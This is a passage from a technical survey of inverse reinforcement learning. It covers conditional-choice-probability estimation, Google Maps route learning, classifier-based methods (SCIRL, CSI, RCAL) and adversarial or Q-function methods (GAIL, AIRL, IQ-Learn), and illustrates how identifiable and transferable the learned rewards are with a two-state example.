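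Rust concluded that Zurcher looked ahead. The evidence was strongest in the pooled data, but the tests also showed that the newer buses and the 1975 buses shouldn't be pooled. Testing the two groups separately gave p-values of 0.029 and 0.053 against the hypothesis that Zurcher was short-sighted. Ferrall reprocessed the raw data in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (2021) and found two types of error in the original analysis.

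Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to avoid solving the inner problem again for every candidate reward. Their conditional-choice-probability estimator uses the fact that the record already shows how the expert will behave later:

1. Estimate the expert's policy by counting actions in each state, and estimate the transition probabilities if they are unknown.
2. Assuming that the expert follows this policy from the next step on, compute the expected discounted total of each feature, and of entropy, after each action.
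3. Choose the reward weights that best explain the current choices, given those totals.

Step 2 requires one linear system per feature and one for entropy, solved once. Step 3 is then an ordinary logistic regression.

Let $\theta$ again be the reward for staying in B in the two-state example with the noisy expert. Compared with staying in A, moving to B raises the expected discounted number of later stays in B by 0.443 and lowers later entropy by 0.095. The soft margin in A is therefore $0.443\,\theta-0.095$. The margin implied by the observed frequencies is $\ln(0.586/0.414)=0.348$. Equating the two margins gives $\theta=1$ without a search.

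Hotz and Miller's method saves computation but loses statistical accuracy, because counts are unreliable in rarely visited states and their errors carry over into every later total. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) proposed repeating the procedure, each time replacing the counted policy with the one that the fitted reward implies. If this converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested algorithm. The nested algorithm and Hotz and Miller's method both still need the transition probabilities, and Kang stresses that both become impractical as the number of state variables grows, because the nested algorithm needs too much computation to solve the inner problem and Hotz and Miller's method needs too much data to estimate the transitions.

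### Google Maps

A model that assigns probabilities to routes can also infer a driver's destination from the route so far. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did this using data from more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving, and also predicted the driver's next turn and the rest of the route.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Google's worldwide road network, which has 200 million states, and trained the final model for 1.4 GPU-years. They learned a reward instead of cloning a policy because every destination needs its own policy. A table of policies would grow with the square of the number of road segments, while one reward table serves all destinations. Google can also compute the rewards in advance and then answer each request with a fast route search.

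Their method treats the next $H$ turns as noisy choices and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. With $H=0$ it reduces to maximum-margin planning, with $H=1$ to Ramachandran and Amir's choice model, and with no limit on $H$ to maximum entropy. The table shows how often the best route under each reward exactly matched a driver's route in nine metropolitan areas. The large reward model combines a neural network with a separate parameter for every road segment.

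| Method | Linear reward | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 40.3% | – |
| Hand-tuned penalties, no learning | 42.7% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Ramachandran and Amir's choice model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Noisy for the next $H$ turns | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Modelling the noise improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points over maximum-margin planning. The horizon $H$, which sets how far ahead the noise extends, hardly affected accuracy, and the new method's 0.2-point lead is significant only at a lenient threshold of $p<0.122$. However, training with $H=10$ was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Maximum entropy also had trouble converging when rewards were close to zero. Routing has no discount factor, so if driving in circles carries almost no penalty, the soft value, which sums over infinitely many looping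 routes, can become infinite.

Worldwide, the learned reward matched 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%. The often-quoted 24% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and Barnes and colleagues could measure it only in the test areas.

Better route predictions did not always come with higher likelihood. Under maximum entropy, replacing the linear reward with one parameter per road segment raised exact matches from 45.2% to 49.2%, but increased the average log loss from 4.4 to 26.7. Log loss has no upper limit, so this could happen if the larger model assigned very low probability to the routes taken on a minority of trips.

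The learned rewards also reflect more than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward on that segment, which offset the error. Barnes and colleagues also trained a separate reward for each region and found that accuracy dropped when they used one region's reward in another.

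## Classifiers whose scores are action values (2012 to 2017)

Hotz and Miller avoided repeated planning but still had to estimate the transition probabilities. Geist (2016), in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, explains that this is hard for machines that talk to people because the person's behavior determines the transitions, people are difficult to simulate, and real users soon tire of a bad controller. Geist and several colleagues therefore looked for a way to derive a reward from an ordinary classifier.

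A multi-class classifier computes a score $q(s,a)$ for every action and picks the action with the highest score. An optimal policy does the same with action values. If we read the scores as optimal action values, Bellman's equation turned around gives the reward they imply:

$$R_q(s,a)=q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

The scores then satisfy Bellman's equations for $R_q$, so the classifier's choices are optimal under that reward and no policy search is needed. In the two-state example, the true reward is recovered if the scores in A are 1 for moving and 0.5 for staying, and the scores in B are 0.5 for moving and 2 for staying. For instance, the reward for staying in B is $2-0.5\times2=1$.

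The catch is that ordinary classifier training ignores what happens after the action, so nothing makes the scores behave like values.

### SCIRL: putting the expert's future into the scores

In 2012 Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, introduced a method called SCIRL that builds the future into the classifier's inputs. It assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of state features, $R_\theta(s)=\theta\cdot\phi(s)$. Let $\mu_E(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature totals after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert's policy from then on. The expert's action value under $R_\theta$ is $\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a)$. SCIRL takes three steps:

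1. Estimate $\mu_E(s,a)$ for every action in each recorded state.
2. Train a linear classifier with scores $\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a)$ to pick the expert's actions.
3. Return the classifier's weights $\theta$ as the reward weights.

This is close to Hotz and Miller's procedure without its entropy term. If the transition probabilities are known, the first step takes about as much computation as evaluating a single policy, because the same matrix inverse is used for all the features.

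In the two-state example, the features indicate the current state. In A, the expert's totals are $(1,1)$ after moving and $(1.5,0.5)$ after staying. In B, they are $(0,2)$ after staying and $(0.5,1.5)$ after leaving. In both states the expert's action scores higher by $0.5(\theta_B-\theta_A)$, the same margin as in Ng and Russell's programme. Minimising the hinge loss with a small penalty on the squared length of $\theta$ gives $\theta=(-1,+1)$, a correct reward up to scale and a constant.

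### What the error bound assumes

Let $\rho_E(s)$ be the long-run share of time that the expert spends in state $s$, and let $R$ be SCIRL's reward. Klein and colleagues prove that

$$0\le\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_R(s)-V^E_R(s)\big]\le\frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar\epsilon_Q+\epsilon_c\,\frac{2\gamma\,\|R\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The middle quantity is the return gap under the learned reward, averaged over the expert's states. On the right, $\epsilon_c$ is the share of those states where the classifier picks the wrong action, and $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward. Errors in $\mu_E$ enter through $\bar\epsilon_Q$, the average difference between the largest and smallest score error in a state.

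The proof bounds the gain from the best single deviation from the expert's policy in each state. Where the classifier agrees with the expert, the gain is at most the spread of the score errors. Where it disagrees, the gain can be larger by up to $2\gamma\|R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, because the immediate reward depends only on the state and the two actions differ only in what follows. The discounted sum of these gains is at least as large as the return gap, but it is taken along the path of the policy that is optimal for $R$, whereas the earlier identity summed advantage gaps along the expert's path, where the data are.

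The coefficient $C_f$ accounts for this change of path. It measures how much more often some sequence of policies could visit a state than the expert does. It is at least 1, and it is infinite if other policies can reach a state where the expert spends no time in the long run. In the two-state example, the expert ends up in B forever, but another policy could return to A. The bound is therefore infinite, even though SCIRL finds a correct reward if the record includes A.

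The bound is loose even in the best case. If $C_f=1$, the feature totals are exact, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the classifier errs in 1% of states, the bound is 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, where returns can reach 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 198, and the largest possible gap is 200.

The all-zero reward has a return gap of zero, so it meets the bound trivially. Klein and colleagues argue that the classifier is very unlikely to return it. When every score is tied, the classifier picks an action at random, and with five actions it is wrong 80% of the time.

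### Recordings of the expert alone

SCIRL needs $\mu_E$ for actions that the expert never took. If the only data are the expert's own runs, Klein and colleagues assume that any other action wastes one step without collecting any features, after which the expert carries on:

$$\hat\mu_E(s,a)=\gamma\,\hat\mu_E(s,a_E)\qquad\text{for } a\ne a_E.$$

Klein's *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013) compares this to a passenger who briefly tugs at the steering wheel before the driver corrects the car. Klein warns that the assumption probably fails where one wrong action leads to a failure the expert can't undo. The error bound doesn't cover such cases.

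In the two-state example, under this assumption, the expert's action leads by $(1-\gamma)\,\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a_E)$, which is $0.5(\theta_A+\theta_B)$ in A and $\theta_B$ in B. The shortest weight vector that makes both leads at least 1 is $(1,1)$. The resulting reward is the same in every state, so every policy is optimal, even though the classifier fits the expert perfectly. The answer to the all-zero reward problem therefore doesn't carry over to this version of SCIRL.

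In larger problems, the penalty on $\theta$ makes the solution a positively weighted sum of the feature totals in the expert's record. When the features mark states, SCIRL therefore rewards only the states the expert has visited. This reward can still be useful if a good driver mostly visits good states.

### CSI: classify, then regress

SCIRL works only with linear classifiers and needs an estimate of $\mu_E$. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, removed both requirements with a method called CSI. Any classifier with a score function will do, and the dynamics come in afterwards:

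1. Train the classifier on the expert's state–action pairs to get scores $q$.
2. For each recorded transition $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$, from the expert or anyone else, compute the target $\hat r_i=q(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s_i',a')$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $\hat r_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$, and return it as the reward.

The regression replaces the transition probabilities. A single target depends on where that particular transition happened to lead, but a regression predicts the average target, which is $R_q(s,a)$. Klein's thesis gives the corresponding bound on the return gap:

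$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_c\,\Delta_q+\epsilon_R\,(1+C_*)\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_q$ is the widest range of scores within any one state, and $\epsilon_R$ is the regression error, averaged over the expert's states for whichever policy makes it largest. The coefficient $C_*$ is the counterpart of $C_f$ for only the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, so it is smaller. It multiplies only the regression error, so it would not matter if the regression were perfect, but a perfect regression requires data on actions the expert avoids.

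Without such data, CSI also relies on an assumption, and gives every action the expert didn't take a target 1 below the lowest target of any expert action. Suppose the classifier scores the two-state expert's actions at 0.5 and the others at −0.5. The expert's actions then get $0.5-0.5\times0.5=0.25$ in both states, and the others get −0.75. This reward depends only on whether an action matches the expert's. After someone rewires the controls in A, a planner using this reward presses "move" forever, as a clone would.

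### RCAL: penalising the implied reward

Both methods output a reward, so obtaining a policy still requires planning. In *Learning from demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) examined when this extra step is worthwhile. In their experiments, classifiers did well when the true reward was informative at most steps, while reward learning did better when rewards were sparse and good behaviour therefore required looking far ahead.

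Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, tried to give a classifier the same advantage. Their method, RCAL, trains scores with a large-margin loss and penalises the size of the implied reward:

$$\min_q\ \frac1{N_E}\sum_{i}\Big(\max_a\big[q(s_i,a)+\ell_i(a)\big]-q(s_i,a_i)\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_j\Big|q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_{a}q(s_j',a)\Big|.$$

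The first sum runs over $N_E$ expert choices, and $\ell_i(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The second sum runs over $N_P$ transitions, which can include other agents' behaviour. It links the scores in one state to the scores in the next, so data about the dynamics can influence the classifier even in states with no expert choices. The resulting policy picks the top-scoring action without planning. Piot and colleagues build the scores as a sum of small decision trees, adding one at a time in the direction that most reduces the objective. The user doesn't have to choose features, but the penalty isn't convex, so the search may stop short of the best solution.

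RCAL's penalty also counts random variation in the next state's value as reward. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. At a discount factor of 0.5, the action's value is 0.5, so the implied reward is 0.5 for the first transition and −0.5 for the second. CSI's regression averages these to zero, while RCAL adds a penalty of 0.5 for each. Piot and colleagues note that their penalty is at least as large as a penalty on the expected reward.

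### Highway and Garnet tests

The Highway test is a simulated three-lane road with random traffic. The driver can steer left or right, accelerate, brake or hold speed. The 729 states combine the car's position, the nearest other car's position and three speeds. The expert acts optimally under a reward of 1 for top speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision.

In the 2012 test, Klein and colleagues recorded between 9 and 400 expert transitions, repeated each condition 50 times and averaged the true value of the resulting policy over all states. SCIRL used only the expert's data. It did better with about ten transitions than a plain classifier did with 400. With about a hundred, it matched Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had the exact model. Both came close to the expert. One run of SCIRL was about a hundred times faster than 70 rounds of projection.

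However, the comparison gave SCIRL an advantage over the classifier. Klein and colleagues used the simulator's full dynamics to compute the exact optimal policy for SCIRL's reward. The classifier had no access to the dynamics and could not generalise from one state to another with its features, although all 729 states counted equally in the score.

Klein later compared CSI with SCIRL over 100 repetitions, again with expert data only. On Highway, CSI was slightly but significantly better from 49 transitions upward. On the mountain-car problem, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, CSI was better with 10 transitions ($p\approx10^{-12}$), but the difference was not significant at the 1% level with 30, 100 or 300.

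Piot and colleagues replaced the exact planner with LSPI, a method that learns a policy from a fixed set of transitions, and gave every method the same data. They also used structured Garnets, randomly generated decision problems in which each action leads to a cluster of neighbouring states. Their Garnets had up to 100,000 states, a random tenth of which gave a reward of 1. They generated 100 Garnets with 100 expert recordings each. For Highway they used 100 sets of five expert runs. In both problems the score was the fraction of the expert's value that the learner lost, and one condition added 100 random runs of ten steps. The plain classifier in the table is RCAL with $\lambda=0$.

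| Problem | Expert data only | With random runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | RCAL beats the plain classifier; LSPI fails to converge on SCIRL's reward | RCAL and SCIRL about equal, both far ahead of the plain classifier |
| Garnets | RCAL slightly ahead of the plain classifier; SCIRL does poorly | RCAL clearly ahead of all the others |

SCIRL's lead over classification in 2012 thus depended on having a good planner. Its poor results with expert data alone are weak evidence against its rewards, since LSPI had almost no data about actions the expert didn't take. The Garnets also suited RCAL, whose penalty favours sparse rewards. Each of these tests scored a policy in the environment where the expert had acted. None measured how close the learned reward was to the true one, or used it to plan under different dynamics.

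### A one-to-one map and an arbitrary level

*Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, formalizes the link between classification and reward learning. Every score function implies exactly one reward through the inverted Bellman equation, and every reward has exactly one optimal action-value function, because repeated Bellman sweeps converge to the same function from any starting guess. The map between score functions and rewards is therefore one-to-one. The paper redefines both problems in terms of set-policies, which assign a set of actions to each state, and shows that the same map then links their solutions. A score function that ranks the expert's actions highest corresponds to a reward that makes them optimal, and vice versa.

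The equivalence is between large sets of solutions. A classifier's loss depends only on differences between scores in the same state. Klein justifies rescaling the scores by noting that the choice of action depends on their relative values, not their absolute values. But the inverted Bellman equation compares scores in different states, so its result also depends on the overall level of the scores in each state.

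Take the true action values in the two-state example as scores, and subtract 2 from both scores in B.

| State | Action | Score | Implied reward | Shifted score | Implied reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | move | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |

Every margin is unchanged, so the hinge loss, the log loss and the error rate are the same for both sets of scores. But the reward is now 0 for staying in B and 1 for moving out of A.

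In the original environment this does no harm. Adding $c(s)$ to all the scores in each state $s$ changes the implied reward by

$$c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s'),$$

which is potential shaping with potential $-c$. The trouble starts when the dynamics change, because the added term has the old transition probabilities built into it. With the controls in A rewired as before, the shifted reward pays 2 in total for pressing "move" forever and nothing for going to B. The planner stays in A and earns no true reward. Lowering B's scores by anything over two thirds is enough to cause this.

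In practice, the level depends on details of how the classifier is trained. If a table of scores starts at zero and is trained by gradient descent on the log loss, the changes within each state sum to zero, so each state's scores keep an average of zero. With the true margins, that level happens to lead the planner to B after the rewiring. If the top score in each state is set to zero instead, the implied reward equals the advantage, and the planner presses "move" forever. CSI uses whatever level its classifier produces. An extreme level also makes CSI's regression harder, because the targets grow while the margins stay the same.

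SCIRL has less freedom because its scores are the expert's action values for some reward that depends only on the state. The level of the scores in each state follows from $\theta$, and in the two-state example only the scale and a constant added to both rewards remain undetermined. This relies on the true reward also depending only on the state.

RCAL's penalty does determine a level. With the true margins and all four transitions in the data, the absolute implied rewards sum to 1 at the true level and to 3 after the shift, and every other level gives a larger sum than the true one. But a faultless expert's choices don't reveal the true margins. If RCAL must make every margin at least 1 and $\lambda$ is small, its minimum gives a reward of $\tfrac23$ for staying in B and $-\tfrac23$ for staying in A. Under the rewired controls, pressing "move" forever then has exactly the same value as going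 to B, so the planner does not favour B. A later two-step method sets the level with a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action in every state.

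## Adversarial and Q-function methods and what their rewards mean (2016 to 2026)

SCIRL and CSI return a reward, and getting a policy from it requires a separate planning step. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether people who only want a policy should learn a reward first, since doing so takes a lot of computation and researchers often judged the reward by the policy it led to. They worked out which policy results from learning a reward and then planning with it, and built a method, GAIL, that aims for that policy directly.

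### Reward learning as matching visits

Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. These counts determine both the return, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the policy. In the two-state example at temperature 1, the counts for the noisy expert who starts in A are 0.789 for moving from A and 0.557 for staying there. Dividing 0.789 by the sum of the two counts gives 0.586, the expert's probability of moving when in A.

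Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL with a penalty $\psi$ on the reward. They work with costs, and in terms of rewards the problem is

$$\min_r\ \Big\{\psi(r)+\max_\pi\Big[H(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's total discounted entropy. Suppose first that the penalty is constant. Each $r(s,a)$ then multiplies a difference in visits, just as a Lagrange multiplier does in the problem

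$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \rho_\pi(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s,a.$$

The possible visits form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave in them, so the two problems have the same value, and planning with the recovered reward has exactly one solution. That solution must satisfy the constraints, so it has the same visits as the expert and therefore the same policy. This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a separate feature for every state–action pair.

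With a general convex penalty, learning a reward and then planning with it solves

$$\min_\pi\ -H(\pi)+\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The inner maximum measures how far apart the two sets of visits are, and the penalty determines which distance it uses. Allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, gives Abbeel and Ng's distance. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1 instead gives Syed and Schapire's game. Ho and Ermon note that both methods may fail to imitate the expert if none of the allowed rewards explains the expert's behaviour.

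The result applies only to the policy. Potential shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start state, so it cancels in the difference between the learner's and the expert's returns. A shaped reward is therefore as good a solution as the original.

### GAIL

Exact matching is impractical with limited data. A recording from a large environment leaves out most state–action pairs, and a learner that matched it exactly would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the distance into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the visits are equal and which a classifier can estimate. GAIL repeats three steps:

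1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state–action pairs.
2. Train a neural network, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. Improve the policy with a reinforcement learning step that rewards pairs the discriminator attributes to the expert.

GAIL trains in the same way as generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images. It needs no transition probabilities, but the learner has to practise in the environment.

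Ho and Ermon tested how well GAIL imitated experts on nine simulated control tasks, using expert recordings of about 50 steps each. On the larger tasks it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert at every data size they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. The neural-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

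The discriminator supplies rewards during training, but the reward it ends up with isn't useful. Kang shows that the log-odds of the best discriminator, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, equal the log of the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's. The table gives these values for the noisy expert and a learner that chooses its action by coin toss in every state.

| Choice | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | Log-odds |
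|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in A | 0.789 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Staying in A | 0.557 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Staying in B | 0.519 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Leaving B | 0.135 | 0.25 | −0.62 |

At this stage the log-odds resemble a reward, and staying in B has the highest value. They shrink toward zero as the learner improves. Once the learner's visits match the expert's, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and all four log-odds are zero, so successful training ends with an all-zero reward.

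### AIRL and the soft advantage

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it would keep some information at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and only $f$ is trainable. The log-odds are now $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A learner that uses them as its reward maximises the total of $f$ plus entropy, so it is soft planning with $f$ as the reward.

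If the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator again outputs one half everywhere. But one half now requires $\exp f(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)$, and $\pi$ has become $\pi_E$, so

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q_\eta(s,a)-V_\eta(s)\qquad\text{at temperature } 1.$$

This is the expert's soft advantage, and Kang's criticism starts here. Hotz and Miller also obtain the expert's log-probabilities, by counting actions, so the adversarial game adds no information about the expert.

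Using the soft advantage as a reward also has a drawback. It is the same $\log\pi_E$ reward that makes reward learning equivalent to cloning, and a soft planner with this reward follows the expert's old policy whatever the transition probabilities. After someone rewires the controls in state A, the planner presses "move" with probability 0.586, as a clone would, whereas with the true reward it would press "stay" with that probability.

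### Separating reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two trainable parts, a reward $g$ that depends only on the state and a potential $h$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the expert's soft advantage has the same form, $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. One solution is then $g=r$ and $h=V$. To see whether there are others, write $\Delta=h-V$ and $\delta=g-r$ for the errors. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

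$$\delta(s)-\Delta(s)+\gamma\Delta(s')=0\qquad\text{for every possible transition from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

If $s$ can lead to two different states, $\Delta$ must be equal in both. If chains of such pairs link all the states, $\Delta$ is a constant $c$, and the error in the reward is $(1-\gamma)c$ in every state. AIRL then recovers the true reward up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

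In the two-state example, suppose every step that starts in B earns a reward of 1, whether the agent stays or leaves. At temperature 1, the expert then goes to B with probability 0.622 from either state, so $f$ must be −0.474 for going to B and −0.974 for going to A. From state A, these two values differ by $0.5\,(h(B)-h(A))=0.5$, so $h(B)-h(A)=1$. Substituting this back gives $g(B)-g(A)=1$, which is the true difference in reward.

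The argument has four requirements, and Kang shows that the reward becomes ambiguous again if any of them fails.

**The reward must depend only on the state.** The usual two-state reward is given for staying in B but not for leaving it, and no choice of $g(s)$ and $h$ can fit the resulting behaviour. The formula makes the log-odds of going to B the same from both states, but the noisy expert's are 0.348 in A and 1.349 in B. If $g$ can also depend on the action, a perfect fit is possible for every choice of $h$, so fitting the behaviour no longer identifies the right $g$. With $h=0$, $g$ is the soft advantage again.

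**The states must be linked.** Suppose an environment has a day group and a night group of states, and every action leads from one group to the other. Adding one constant to $h$ for all day states and another for all night states changes the learned rewards of the two groups by different amounts but leaves the fit perfect. Planning with the learned reward could then produce the wrong behavior in an environment where the agent can stay in one group.

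**The environment must be deterministic.** The soft advantage of an action doesn't depend on which state the action happens to lead to, but AIRL's formula does, so an exact fit may be impossible. Kang credits Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) with a fix that replaces $h(s')$ with its average under a learned model of the transitions. The fit can then be exact, but the reward may still be ambiguous. Suppose that in every state, one action always leads to state M and the other leads to L or H with equal probability. A potential of 0 in L, 1 in M and 2 in H averages 1 under both actions, so it doesn't affect choices. With a discount factor of 0.5, rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in L, M and H therefore produce the same behaviour as no reward.

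**Training must reach the exact optimum.** If the learner hasn't matched the expert, $f$ partly reflects the learner's own policy, and adversarial training often fails to converge. AIRL also can't be used when only recordings are available, because the learner has to act in the environment throughout training.

The state-only version also requires knowing which state followed each action. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes that this is often infeasible without a faithful simulator and uses the version with actions instead, so its learned reward may contain shaping. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recovering the reward up to a constant likewise depends on the true reward being a function of the state alone.

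### Tests of recovery and transfer

Fu and colleagues tested reward recovery on randomly generated problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in one state. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward also depended on actions learned a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and planned with each learned reward. The state-only reward produced an optimal policy, but the action-dependent reward produced one only slightly better than chance.

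Randomly drawn transitions suit the method even though they aren't deterministic. A false potential goes undetected only if it has the same average under all four actions in each of the 16 states. This condition gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and with random coefficients only a constant potential satisfies them all.

They also tested transfer on two simulated control tasks. In one, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze, and they then moved the gap in the wall to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the other, they shrank and disabled two of an ant model's legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body round and crawled with the remaining legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the transferred GAIL policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. AIRL's reward therefore transferred well enough for the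 ant to move forward, but the resulting policy scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

AIRL with an action-dependent reward performed about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation. Restricting the reward to states cut the score on one task, Half-Cheetah, from 1,839.8 to 891.9, so the version that transfers best may imitate less well in the original environment.

Matching the expert's state visits can also fail when the learner trains in a changed environment. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, recorded an ant's states under normal gravity and trained a GAIL learner under half gravity. GAIL succeeded when gravity was the same for both and failed when it differed. One likely reason is that the expert's visits are hard or impossible to reproduce under different physics. Their method stores the learner's runs whose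 states have most closely resembled the expert's so far, and uses AIRL to imitate those runs instead. It produced much better policies than the baselines under changed gravity, density and friction. They did not plan with a recovered reward, so the experiments test only imitation across environments.

### Adversarial soft advantage fitting

AIRL trains both a score $f$ and a policy $\pi$, although at the optimum one is just the logarithm of the other. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, removed the duplication. Their discriminator judges a whole run by comparing a trainable policy $\tilde\pi$ with the policy $\pi_G$ that generated the learner's latest runs:

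$$D=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\prod_t\pi_G(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The transition probabilities would appear in all three products, so they cancel. For any $\pi_G$, the discriminator is best when $\tilde\pi$ gives the expert's runs the same probabilities as the expert's own policy does. The learner therefore trains the discriminator, copies $\tilde\pi$ into $\pi_G$, collects new runs and repeats, without ever taking a reinforcement learning step.

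Long runs make this classifier hard to train, so Barde and colleagues also applied it to shorter windows and to single steps. The single-step version assumes that the learner and expert spend equal time in each state, which is true only once the learner has learned to imitate the expert. In the two-state example, the noisy expert spends 1.31 times as long in B as the coin-tossing learner. The classifier would fit best if the two action probabilities in B added up to 1.31, but they must add up to 1, so the first estimate of the policy is distorted. Later rounds can correct it as the learner's state visits become more like the expert's.

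The method matched or beat GAIL and AIRL on all but one of the tasks, and its performance rarely dropped after reaching the expert's level. This stability helps because someone without a reward can't tell when to stop training. In Pommerman, a game where players trap each other with bombs, all three versions and plain cloning beat GAIL and AIRL. Barde and colleagues tested only imitation and left robust rewards to future work. A reward read from $\log\tilde\pi$ would be the soft advantage, with the drawback described above.

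### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the discriminator as well. They train a single function $Q(s,a)$, which implies both a policy, $\pi_Q(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q(s,a)$, and a reward:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_Q(s'),\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

This is the inverted Bellman equation of SCIRL's successors with a soft maximum, and Geist is an author of both lines of work. IQ-Learn chooses $Q$ to maximise

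$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}\Big[r_Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{4\alpha}r_Q(s,a)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big],$$

where the visits $\rho_E$ now sum to 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other penalties correspond to other distances between the expert's and the learner's visits. The objective is concave in $Q$, so a table of values has no false maxima, though a neural network may. To get a reward from the trained function, the user takes a transition and computes $Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')$. Averaged over next states, this equals $r_Q(s,a)$.

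Kang shows what the objective contains. By the cancellation that turns soft gaps into a return gap, its terms without the penalty add up to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big],$$

which is the log-likelihood that cloning maximises. With exact averages, therefore, the penalty is the only difference between IQ-Learn and cloning. RCAL had the same structure in 2014, with a large-margin loss and absolute values in place of the log loss and squares. The squared penalty also shares RCAL's problem with random transitions.

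As with classifier scores, the likelihood leaves the level of $Q$ in each state open. The penalty alone decides which of the shaped rewards IQ-Learn returns, and it picks the one with the smallest average square along the expert's path. In the two-state example, take the noisy expert who starts in A, and make the penalty so weak that the policy fits exactly. The result is:

| Choice | True reward | IQ-Learn's reward |
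|---|---|---|
| Moving in A | 0 | 0.02 |
| Staying in A | 0 | −0.26 |
| Staying in B | 1 | 0.46 |
| Leaving B | 0 | −0.82 |

The correlation between the two columns, weighted by the expert's visits, is 0.79. A noiseless planner with the learned reward still goes to B after someone rewires the controls. But the learned reward has a large penalty for leaving B that the expert's true reward lacks.

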